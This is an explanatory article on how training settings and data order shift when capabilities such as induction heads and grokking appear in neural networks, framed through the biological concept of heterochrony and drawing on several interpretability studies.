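# Heterochrony in neural network training through data order and schedules

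## What does it mean for a capability to appear earlier or later in training?

In biology, heterochrony is a change in the timing of development, such as a limb that starts to grow sooner than it did in an ancestor or a juvenile stage that lasts longer. Artificial neural networks also develop. A network can do nothing useful at the start of training, and it gains abilities, some gradually and some suddenly, over thousands or millions of small adjustments. Changing the size of the adjustments, the order of the examples, or another setting with no obvious connection to an ability can shift when that ability appears by thousands of adjustments, even if the network and task stay the same.

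How much we can infer from when an ability appears in training depends on how easily that time changes and on what changes it. These factors determine how strongly an early appearance suggests that training favours the ability, or a late one suggests that it is hard or unnatural.

### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. A number called the seed determines their starting values and often also how the data is shuffled, so a second run with the same seed and settings should roughly repeat the first.

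Training then repeats the same steps. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs were. An algorithm, usually a variant of stochastic gradient descent, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Each time all the weights are adjusted this way is called an update. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next.

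In its simplest form the update of a single weight w at step t is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · [ g(t) + λ · w(t) ]

where g(t) is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Its schedule is the plan by which η changes over the run: a common one raises η from near zero during a short warmup and then lowers it again over the remaining updates. The term with λ is weight decay, a constant pull towards zero. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that receives no gradient loses 0.1% of its size at every update and half of it in about 700. A weight that helps to lower the loss keeps getting pushed back out, so it survives.

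Developers can also schedule the training data. A curriculum puts examples in a deliberate order, typically with easy ones first. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models train, described a curriculum that starts with orderly text such as the Wall Street Journal and switches to messy social-media posts once the model has learned the structure. She came to think that an easy start does harm at scale. In data-mixture annealing, developers give more weight to selected data, such as mathematics, code or carefully edited prose, in the last part of training, usually while the learning rate falls.

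To find out when a capability appeared, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training, and test each one. The overall loss curve doesn't show enough detail. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes overall loss that falls smoothly while the loss on individual pieces of text jumps down, and sometimes back up. Some studies use many checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, for example, draws on more than 1,400. But Saphra notes that companies rarely give access to intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Judging whether a capability appeared early or late requires comparing at least two runs, which is one reason so much of the evidence on timing comes from small models.

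### Induction heads and grokking

Two capabilities have become the standard specimens for this kind of work. One belongs to language models and the other to toy arithmetic.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives weight to certain earlier tokens and carries information forward from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that completes the pattern A B … A → B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token's representation information about the token before it. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability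 of that token coming next.

The rule works whatever A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues test for it on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing English doesn't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output makes that token more likely (copying). A head's prefix-matching score measures how strongly it does prefix matching.

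The effect is visible in ordinary text. The name "Dursleys" recurs in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and a model predicts the name's last token, "leys", far better once induction heads have formed. But it becomes worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models' in-context learning, measured as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and stayed there. One-layer models showed neither change. No change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay was scheduled in that window, so nothing in the training schedule obviously triggered the event. However, the window applies to one family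 of training recipes and shifts with batch size, among other things.

Grokking is when a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on a random half of the 9,409 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) still uses this set-up.

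In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a network trained on only 30% of the pairs reached 100% accuracy on them after about 200 steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs began to rise sharply only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100, which took about 45 times as long as for the training pairs. The stretch before the sharp rise is a plateau, a period in which a measure hardly moves before it changes sharply.

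The length of that plateau varies widely between experiments. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), on addition with modulus 113, the network had nearly fitted its training data by step 800 and solved the unseen pairs by step 1,939. The baseline run in *Grokfast* (2024), on multiplication with modulus 97, took 97.3 times as many updates to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs as on training pairs. These experiments differ in several settings at once, so comparing them does not show what causes the difference in delay. *Exploring Grokking* provides a cleaner comparison. When the network trained on 45% of the pairs instead of 30%, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together, with almost no delay.

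### Heterochrony in biology

The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel coined the word "heterochrony" in the 1870s for exceptions to his Biogenetic Law. The law held that "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny", meaning that a developing embryo runs quickly through the adult forms of its ancestors. On this view, the gill slits of a human embryo represented an adult fish. An exception was an organ that appeared earlier or later in the embryo than the ancestral order predicted. Smith (2003) points out in *Time's arrow* that Haeckel was therefore comparing an embryo with the history of its lineage, not with another embryo.

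According to *Further Development 24.1.2*, an Oxford University Press textbook supplement, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had undermined Haeckel's law in 1828, before Haeckel formulated it, by observing that embryos never pass through the adult stages of other animals. Instead, different animals share embryonic stages. All vertebrate embryos have gill slits for a time, which develop into gills in fish and parts of the jaw or ear in other vertebrates. Haeckel's scheme also required new species to arise by adding a step to the end of an older development. That would place species in a single line leading up to humans, but descent from common ancestors produces branches. By the mid-1890s many exceptions had accumulated, and the law did not survive. Embryos do go through an orderly sequence of stages, but Haeckel was wrong to read that sequence as a record of evolutionary history.

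Gavin de Beer, a British embryologist writing from 1930 onwards, separated heterochrony from recapitulation and used the word for differences in developmental timing between related species, as most biologists do today. Stephen Jay Gould's book *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977) revived general interest in the subject, but Gould narrowed the term again to cover only shifts that produced a parallel between development and ancestry, and he worked mostly with size and shape. Smith criticizes the research that followed for often using size as a proxy for time, which is misleading wherever size and rate of development evolve independently. More recent work has returned to the relative timing of events.

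McNamara (2012), in *Heterochrony*, sorts the possible changes into six kinds. A process can start earlier or later than in the ancestor, stop earlier or later, or run faster or slower. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, is the classic animal example. Its close relatives among the tiger salamanders lose their gills and become land-dwelling adults, while the axolotl reproduces in what is essentially a larval body (Crowner, Khatri and colleagues, 2019, *Rediscovering the Axolotl as a Model for Thyroid Hormone Dependent Development*). Biologists usually class this as neoteny, in which the body's development slows relative to sexual maturation. The axolotl can still metamorphose but lacks the hormonal signal to do so. Mussies (2026), in *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy*, recounts experiments in which axolotls given thyroid hormone did metamorphose, though often in poor health.

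A shift in timing may or may not change the order of events. Suppose abilities A, B and C appear in one training run at updates 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. A second run in which they appear at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 is slower but follows the same order. In a third run, B appears at 1,000, A at 2,000 and C at 3,000, so the order is different even though the update counts are the same as in the first run. Biologists call this kind of change sequence heterochrony. Marsupials are a good example, since their young must crawl and suckle when they are barely more than embryos. In the fat-tailed dunnart, a small Australian marsupial, the face and forelimbs begin to form about two standard stages earlier than in humans, mice or chickens, according to *Embryology of the fat‐tailed dunnart (Sminthopsis crassicaudata)*. Smith's work on marsupials found that the muscles and bones of the face develop early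 while the forebrain develops late.

The order of events is useful to compare because it does not depend on speed, and biologists have developed several methods for comparing sequences across species. Smith warns, however, that unless one event causes or enables the next, the sequence may just be several unrelated processes finishing at different times.

### A borrowed word

Heterochrony is not an established term in machine learning, but it is used in evolutionary robotics. *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots* (Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues, 2017) lists it as a keyword. Evolved simulated robots have ancestors and descendants. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) describes a mutation that turned a walking robot into a rolling one late in its life, and later mutations that moved the change closer to birth in the robot's descendants.

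Training runs have no family tree as species do. One run inherits nothing from another, and natural selection plays no part. A closer biological parallel is two batches of eggs from one species, raised at different temperatures. Because no run is the ancestral one, "earlier" and "later" are always relative to a reference run that the researcher picks, and a different reference can turn an acceleration into a delay. Unlike palaeontologists, however, researchers who train networks can repeat a whole development with a single setting changed.

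Researchers call the study of networks over the course of training developmental interpretability, a field Kendiukhov (2025) reviews. The biologist's three variables apply to it quite well. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) addresses when a capability will appear (onset), how fast it will grow (rate) and until when a network can still learn it (end).

### Measuring the moment

The emergence time of a capability is the first point in training at which a stated measure of it passes a stated threshold. If m(t) is the measure at step t and θ the threshold, then

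T(θ) = min { t : m(t) > θ }

If the measure never passes θ, the run has no emergence time T, and we can report only that the capability had not appeared by the end of the run. With checkpoints every thousand steps, T is known only to within a thousand steps. Olsson and colleagues had just 15 checkpoints for their large models, and they count this as a weakness in their claim that two changes coincided.

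The choice of measure can matter more than any of this. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 computes its answers. It places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities, so going past a full turn wraps round just as modular addition does. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured the loss with only the circular components left in place. That loss began to fall after about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while loss on unseen pairs stayed flat until about epoch 9,400. The same ability in the same run therefore appears several times later when measured by behaviour than when measured by internal components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers normally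 derive the internal measure from the finished mechanism and apply it to earlier checkpoints, so they need a network that has already learned the ability.

A threshold can be absolute, such as 95% accuracy, or relative to another quantity from the run, such as half of the final score. *Grokfast* uses an absolute threshold to measure its baseline delay and a relative one, 95% of training accuracy, to measure how much its speed-up method helps. The two nearly agree in grokking, because training accuracy is already close to 100%, but they can differ elsewhere. If the best heads in two language models end training with prefix-matching scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the second model never acquires an induction head by an absolute threshold of 0.7, but it may well acquire one first by a threshold of half the final score. The absolute threshold shows when the head became good enough for some purpose, and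 the relative one shows when most of its improvement happened. But a relative threshold based on the final score depends on when the run ended.

The choice of threshold matters more when the capability rises slowly. In the *Exploring Grokking* run, a low threshold puts the emergence time near step 6,000, and a threshold close to 100% puts it near 9,100. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) deals with this by giving each skill two times: an emergent time, when the skill first becomes detectable, and a saturation time, which is how long it then takes to become nearly complete. Skills arrive in distinct stages when the gap between one emergence and the next is longer than the saturation time. Otherwise they overlap, and which came first depends heavily on θ.

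The measure can also fall back below θ after first crossing it. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) examined thirteen training histories of small language models and found capabilities that formed, declined and later recovered. A stricter definition would require the measure to stay above θ for several checkpoints in a row.

That leaves the t in the formula. Time in training has no natural unit, and researchers use at least four training clocks:

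- **Updates** count how often the weights have moved.
- **Tokens** (or examples) count how much data the network has processed, which is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size.
- **Summed learning rate** adds up η over all updates so far. When updates are very small, a run at half the learning rate follows nearly the same path and needs twice as many steps, and this clock cancels the difference.
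- **Loss reached** compares runs at equal overall performance, so it shows whether an ability came early relative to everything else the network was learning.

The clocks can give different answers about which run acquires a capability first. Consider an example with invented numbers, in which two runs both acquire induction heads. Run A uses batches of 500,000 tokens and a constant learning rate of 0.001. Run B doubles both, as developers who double the batch size often raise the learning rate too.

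| Training clock | Run A | Run B | Run B is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 5,000 | 3,000 | earlier |
| Tokens | 2.5 billion | 3 billion | later |
| Summed learning rate | 5 | 6 | later |
| Loss reached | 3.5 | 3.5 | level |

Biologists have the same problem. They have compared species by size, age, landmarks and developmental stage, and Smith finds serious difficulties with each. Using loss as the clock does not solve the problem for networks. *Training, learning and inference* matched states from different runs on loss, on accuracy and on step count, and in every case the matched states went on to acquire different capabilities. An emergence time therefore means little unless its measure, threshold and clock are all stated.

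### What the time could tell us

The timing of an ability can help test which mechanism produces it. Saphra argues that if an internal structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and the jump in in-context learning also came earlier. Each such shift in timing is another chance to check whether the structure and the ability still appear together.

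Early appearance is weaker evidence of what training favours. Training on a larger share of the data can nearly eliminate a delay of almost 9,000 steps, so the timing of grokking seems to reflect the training recipe at least as much as it reflects modular addition. The order in which capabilities appear may be less sensitive to the recipe than their timing. Or perhaps the only thing worth knowing is whether a capability appears under every reasonable recipe and then persists. If an experimenter can change at will when a capability appears, it is unclear how much we can learn from that timing about the capability itself rather than just the settings.

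## What sets the moment at which induction heads form?

In 2022, induction heads seemed to form at an almost fixed point in training. Olsson and colleagues saw them form in the same window in models of very different sizes, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. The change also produced a small bump in the overall loss curve, where most new abilities have no visible effect because the loss is averaged over so many tokens.

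Olsson and colleagues moved the window by changing the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector, called the key, at each earlier token. Their "smeared key" design mixes some of the previous token's key into each key. This does the job of the first head, so a single layer is enough, and even one-layer models gained the jump in in-context learning. The more usual test removes a head from a finished model, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, that shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation gave rise to the ability.

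None of this explained why induction heads form when they do in an ordinary model. In 2025 Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox found that the heads formed after between 64 million and 2 billion training tokens, depending on the batch size.

### A law for ordinary text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to predict when induction heads form from the training setup alone. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens per sequence. They also included six models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a public model family with checkpoints from unusually early in training.

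For each model they plotted the best prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight segments to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final levelling off. They took the bend between the flat start and the rise as the emergence point, so they didn't have to choose a threshold. Across 35 models, the number of updates U at that bend roughly followed

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

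where B is the batch size, C is the context length and T is a constant with ln T = 13.26, or about 574,000. Each update processes B · C tokens, so the number of tokens N at emergence is

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The exponent of B is negative in one formula and positive in the other. A larger batch therefore brings the heads forward on one training clock and pushes them back on another. With a context length of 1,024:

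| | B = 16 | B = 512 | Earlier with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, from the law | 2,800 | 780 | B = 512 |
| Updates, measured | 3,200 | 810 | B = 512 |
| Tokens, from the law | 46 million | 410 million | B = 16 |
| Tokens, measured | 53 million | 430 million | B = 16 |
| Share of the run completed, measured | 5% | 43% | B = 16 |

The measured figures are averages over three seeds, which differed little. They are still approximate, because checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens were 100 million tokens apart.

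A larger batch averages over more text, so each update points in a more accurate direction and the network needs fewer updates to form induction heads. But 32 times as much text doesn't make an update 32 times as useful, so the total number of tokens goes up. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all the models they trained, so the summed learning rate agrees with the update count here.

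The predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = .986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because both counts contain the factor B · C, which varies enormously between runs. A harder test is to fit the law on 80% of the models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In five such tests, the law explained 77% to 93% of the variation, which is still very good for a formula with three fitted parameters.

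But this relationship weakens at large batch sizes, because more text hardly helps once the direction of each update is accurate enough. Going from 16 to 128 sequences per batch cut the measured number of updates before induction heads formed from about 3,200 to 970. Going from 128 to 512 should have cut it by another factor of 1.7, but it fell only to 810.

The exponents also depend on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues first measured how strongly the model's best head attended to the right place, then repeated the fit using how often the model's top prediction correctly continued a repeated random sequence. Raising the batch size from 16 to 512 cuts the number of updates by a factor of 3.6 on the first measure and 7.8 on the second.

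Model size made no detectable difference (p = .97). The only models tested above 350 million weights were the Pythia models, which all used the same batch size and context length, so nobody has tested the two exponents at that scale. Model size may still affect related skills. *The Kinetics of Training* tracked the ability to learn arbitrary labels from a few examples in the prompt. A model with 70 million weights did not acquire it in 143,000 steps. One with 160 million took about 12,400 steps, and models with 410 million and 1 billion took just under 4,000, about five times as long as the induction mechanism took.

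### Earlier is not always better

Early induction heads are not a reliable sign of good training. Aoyama and colleagues found a V-shaped relation between when the heads formed and the final loss. At a context length of 1,024, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Raising it above 64 made them form slightly earlier again, but the final loss went back up.

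The likely reason is that every run had the same budget of a billion tokens, which allows only about 1,900 updates with 512 sequences per batch, compared with 61,000 with 16. The large-batch run forms its induction heads after few updates, but it has few updates left to strengthen them. This probably also explains why larger batches ended with weaker heads. Varying the context length at a fixed batch size produced a similar V, even though Aoyama and colleagues tested all models on 64-token pieces so that long-context models had no advantage.

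### Onset, slope and repetition

Aoyama and colleagues distinguish shifting, where a capability starts to form later, from slanting, where it starts on time but grows more slowly. These correspond to changes of onset and rate in biology. Batch size shifted the onset of induction heads but had no clear effect on the rate. Context length changed both, and no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

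They suspected that short contexts flatten the slope because they contain few repeated word pairs. An induction head predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs" if "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier, so it is useful only if such pairs are likely to repeat. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, they fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected passages so that between 30% and 100% of them contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the slope steeper, and at 30% no induction heads formed.

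The conclusion that repetition doesn't affect when induction heads form rests on weak evidence. Only seven runs produced heads, and in those runs more repetition tended to go with earlier onset (a rank correlation of −0.64). That is too few runs to distinguish this trend from chance.

A count of repeated pairs also combines two properties of a text, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

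Aoyama and colleagues generated text with chosen values of both and trained 60 models on it. Heads formed only above a boundary that approximately follows

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form when a tenth of the tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats must have the same successor as before. If only one in a hundred tokens is a repeat, the requirement rises to 89%. This share, the reliability, matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Text with a repeat frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads. With these values swapped, repeated pairs were equally common, but the induction rule would be wrong nine times out of ten, and no induction heads formed.

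This boundary doesn't hold for real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text, frequency averages about 0.17 and reliability 0.07, far below the boundary, yet models trained on such stretches did form heads. Repetition in real text varies by word. A surname may repeat very reliably, while "the" is followed by something different almost every time. The generated text applied the same repetition rates to all words, which probably made the rule harder to discover. In a further experiment with fully artificial languages, heads formed near the boundary only if a few words were very common, as in real languages, and the words fell into categories.

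### Why there is a plateau at all

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training. The heads' abrupt appearance must therefore come from the way the network learns rather than from a sudden change in the data.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens, using a task simple enough to analyse on paper. Attention is sparse when it falls on only a few tokens, as an induction head's does. In the task, the network sees n random vectors, each made of d numbers. The correct answer is the last vector multiplied by a fixed but unknown matrix, so the network has to learn both to attend to that vector and to multiply it by the right matrix.

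Two quantities track its progress. The first, w, measures how far the network's weights have aligned with the unknown matrix. The other, Δa, is the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the scores of the rest. Both start at zero. The share of attention on the relevant token is

α = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−Δa))

which starts at 1/n, since the network initially spreads its attention evenly. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives two coupled equations:

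dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(n − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(n − 1)) ]

In each equation, the part with √d is the signal from the relevant token, and the last term comes from the irrelevant ones.

At the start w = 0, so the right side of the second equation is zero. Looking at the right token doesn't help a network that has no idea what to do with it, so attention gets no push in any direction. The first equation gives w a push, but only of size 1/(√d · n), because just 1/n of the attention falls on the token that matters. Call this small number λ. While w and Δa are still small, and for large n and d, the equations reduce to

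dw/dt ≈ λ(1 + Δa)  and  dΔa/dt ≈ λw

The weights w and the attention change Δa now drive each other, and the solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. The weights move first. When λt = 0.1, w has reached 0.1 but Δa only 0.005. Later, growth in each speeds up the other, so both grow exponentially.

The loss falls as ½[1 − λ · sinh(2λt)]. Setting this equal to ½(1 − ε) gives the time at which the loss has dropped by a fraction ε, which is the escape time from the plateau:

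t ≈ (√d · n / 2) · ln(2ε · √d · n)

Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau slightly more than twice as long, and so does quadrupling d. In simulations of the full equations, the plateau's length grew almost exactly in proportion to √d · n. The long wait and the sudden drop both come from two smooth processes that depend on each other, and the equations contain no threshold or trigger.

### How repetition shortens the wait

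If the relevant token appears r times in the sequence instead of once, the network starts with r/n of its attention on the copies of that token, λ is r times larger, and the plateau is about r times shorter.

Repetition across training examples works differently. Suppose that in a fraction p of the sequences the relevant token is always the same familiar vector. The network soon learns what to do with that one vector, which gives it a reason to attend to the right position. Once it attends there, it learns to handle all the other vectors faster too. The plateau length becomes proportional to

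√d · n / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.25, the plateau is less than half as long as without repetition. The advantage is temporary, because in the long run the network learns the rarer cases more slowly.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this carries over to induction heads by training four-layer transformers on associative recall. The network reads a list of pairs, such as "Y I A X U R", then a query, such as "A", and must answer with the query's partner, "X". An induction head solves this task. Repetition within the context made the ability emerge up to 4 times sooner, and repetition across examples up to twice as soon. Too much repetition was harmful because the networks learned shortcuts. For example, if the query appears several times in the list, answering with the most common value often works, but this fails on lists without repeats.

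The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, mattered even more in these experiments. On the hardest versions of the simpler task, a one-layer transformer left the plateau almost 100 times sooner with Adam, the usual choice for language models, than with plain stochastic gradient descent. Doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by only about 4%, and doubling the number of attention heads by about 12%. These small effects fit the finding that model size hardly affects when induction heads form in language models.

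### Which part causes the delay?

An induction head has more than two parts that depend on each other. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated them by "clamping": they forced one part of the network to behave correctly from the start of training and watched how the rest learned. Their small transformers saw two labelled images, then a third from the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels shown, kept guessing for a long time, and then abruptly solved the task.

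Singh and colleagues used clamping to identify three parts: one carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the query to the right place, and one copies the label found there to the output. When they supplied the previous-token part, the abrupt change took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they also supplied either matching or copying, the plateau mostly disappeared and the network learned the remaining part smoothly.

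Each part of the induction circuit learns slowly mainly because the other parts are not yet in place, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose performance depends on how close the product of three numbers, a, b and c, is to 1. The push that gradient descent gives to a is (1 − abc) · bc. If all three numbers are 0.1, this push is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the push is 0.9, which is 90 times as strong.

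Data can delay the formation of induction heads by making one component harder to learn, even if the others would form quickly. When Singh and colleagues added more classes of image, the abrupt change came later, and clamping showed that matching, but not copying, had become slower to learn. Adding more labels made copying much slower to learn without doing the same to matching. Both changes look the same on the overall loss curve.

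Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the timing of three similar parts mathematically, for a simplified two-layer transformer that reads a list of item–label pairs and then labels a query. They proved that the parts emerge in a fixed order:

- The output step comes first. Even with untrained attention, the average of everything in the context contains a little of the correct label, so it pays to pass that average on. With N pairs the signal is proportional to 1/N, and this step takes a time proportional to N.
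- Matching comes next. It relies on information about which item came before each label, and the untrained first layer supplies only a faint trace of that. The signal is proportional to 1/N², so this step takes a time proportional to N².
- Attention to the previous token comes last and quickly, because by then the other two parts can make full use of it.

The total time is proportional to the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs quadruples the time. In the recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the length of the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, which is close to the square. But this exponent doesn't apply to induction heads in general. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives and confirms a time proportional to N/log N, where N is the context length, for a transformer that doesn't learn to predict every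 token in turn.

The order in which the circuit's parts form may not be general either. *The Kinetics of Training* uses a previous-token head's attention at step 512, before induction has appeared, to predict when induction will appear in language models. Knowing the previous word is useful on its own in ordinary text, so the previous-token head can probably form before the other parts.

### Do longer contexts speed formation up or slow it down?

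According to the theories of Zucchet and Muşat, longer contexts delay induction heads. According to the law for ordinary text, they hasten them, at least in updates. The measured averages for language models with 16 sequences per batch show how this is possible:

| Context length | Updates at emergence | Tokens at emergence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
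| 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure training time in different units. Longer contexts delay induction heads in language models too when time is measured in tokens. The recall experiments measure time in updates, and converting their results to tokens would only lengthen the delay.

The results on updates differ because a longer context adds different things in each setting. A language model learns from its prediction of every token, so doubling the sequence length doubles the number of predictions it learns from in each update. A longer sequence also contains more repeated pairs. In the recall tasks, the network learns only from its answer to the final query, so a longer list adds wrong places to look but no more predictions. Aoyama and colleagues argue that finding the right token gets harder in language models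 too, but that the extra predictions and repetitions outweigh this.

If so, the benefit should run out once the updates are accurate enough and repetition is plentiful. The table is consistent with this. Lengthening the context from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates by a factor of 3, and going from 256 to 1,024 cut it by a factor of 2.1, but the final doubling cut it by a factor of only 1.1, where the law predicts 1.5. In runs with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the longest contexts delayed the heads even when measured in updates. They are unsure whether harder retrieval is the cause, or whether the reversal would appear under other training recipes. The law may hold only for contexts short enough that extra length still mainly adds useful training signal.

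## Can the order of the data bring a capability forward or hold it back?

Batch size, context length and the repetitiveness of the text usually stay fixed for a whole run. Researchers have also tried changing the data for only part of a run, or keeping the data the same and changing its order. They have given some tokens extra weight for a few hundred steps, removed or repeated selected passages, trained on artificial data before any text, and sorted an entire corpus. Most of these interventions change when some capability emerges, and a few also seem to change the final network.

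### The same extra practice at different times

The most direct test is to apply the same intervention at several points in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a transformer with 3 million weights that trained for 15,000 steps on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code, papers and books. They quadrupled the loss on induction tokens, which complete a pair already seen in the passage, so that mistakes on those tokens moved the weights more. Each run did this for 500 steps, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000, and all the runs had the same initial weights and data order.

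In the run without extra weight, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Extra weight very early in training delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. The window starting at step 2,000 barely changed when they formed. Later windows made them form earlier, at about step 5,000 in the best case. In the last two windows, the induction score rose sharply while the extra weight was still applied.

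Lee and colleagues relate these results to a measure of influence. The influence of example i on example j is how much the loss on j would change if training gave slightly more weight to i. The classical formula assumes that the weights have settled at a single lowest point of the loss, and it gives one answer for the whole run. Lee and colleagues use a version that works at any checkpoint. They sample many slightly altered copies of the checkpoint's weights, favouring copies that still fit the training data, and record the losses ℓ_i and ℓ_j for each copy. Then

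influence(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

where the covariance Cov is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. A negative influence means that the same changes to the weights help with both examples, so practice on i should lower the loss on j. A positive influence means that practice on i should interfere with j.

This explains why influence should peak while an ability is forming. Suppose a share p of the altered copies have the ability and the others lack it, and that having it lowers the two losses by a and b. The difference between the two groups adds

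p(1 − p) · a · b

to the covariance. If half the copies have the ability, this comes to 0.25ab. If only one in twenty has it, it comes to about 0.05ab, and if all or none have it, to zero. In the run without extra weight, the influence of induction tokens on one another fell only gradually for the first 2,000 steps and then dropped quickly. The windows that helped fell in this second period.

A training example's influence can also change sign during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Removing the dog for 100 epochs around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to what the network learned about the cat. Removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most, because by then the network was learning how the two differ.

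The evidence on induction heads is thin, with one run per window and one comparison run. The runs shared a seed, so differences in starting weights can't explain the results, but a network with another seed might respond differently to the same windows. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, show how much seeds can matter. For ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, they recorded when the model could finish copying a repeated string. The skill appeared at widely different points in training, and some small models never acquired it.

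The reason early practice did harm is also unclear. Before the first part of the induction circuit exists, the network may be able to lower its loss on repeated pairs only by memorising common ones. Giving repeated pairs extra weight would then strengthen memorisation as a substitute for induction.

### Deleting and repeating passages

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* covers more models and includes random controls. For Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, the researchers estimated how much each training passage from the period when induction heads form contributed to one particular head. They then retrained the models over that period. In the deletion runs, they prevented the highest-scoring passages from affecting the weights. In the duplication runs, they added extra copies of those passages.

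For the smallest model, they ranked the 1,024,000 passages from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and inserted copies of the top 100,000 after step 900. The copies added about 98 steps' worth of data.

Deleting the selected passages delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those passages made the heads form earlier. Deleting or duplicating random passages had almost no effect. This control matters especially for duplication, because extra passages also mean extra updates, which could make the heads form earlier regardless of what the passages contain. Previous-token heads responded in the same way.

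Many of the top passages were highly repetitive: XML files, mathematical markup, code, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". But repetition alone doesn't explain their effect, because a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for features such as subject area, sped up the heads' formation less than the selected passages did.

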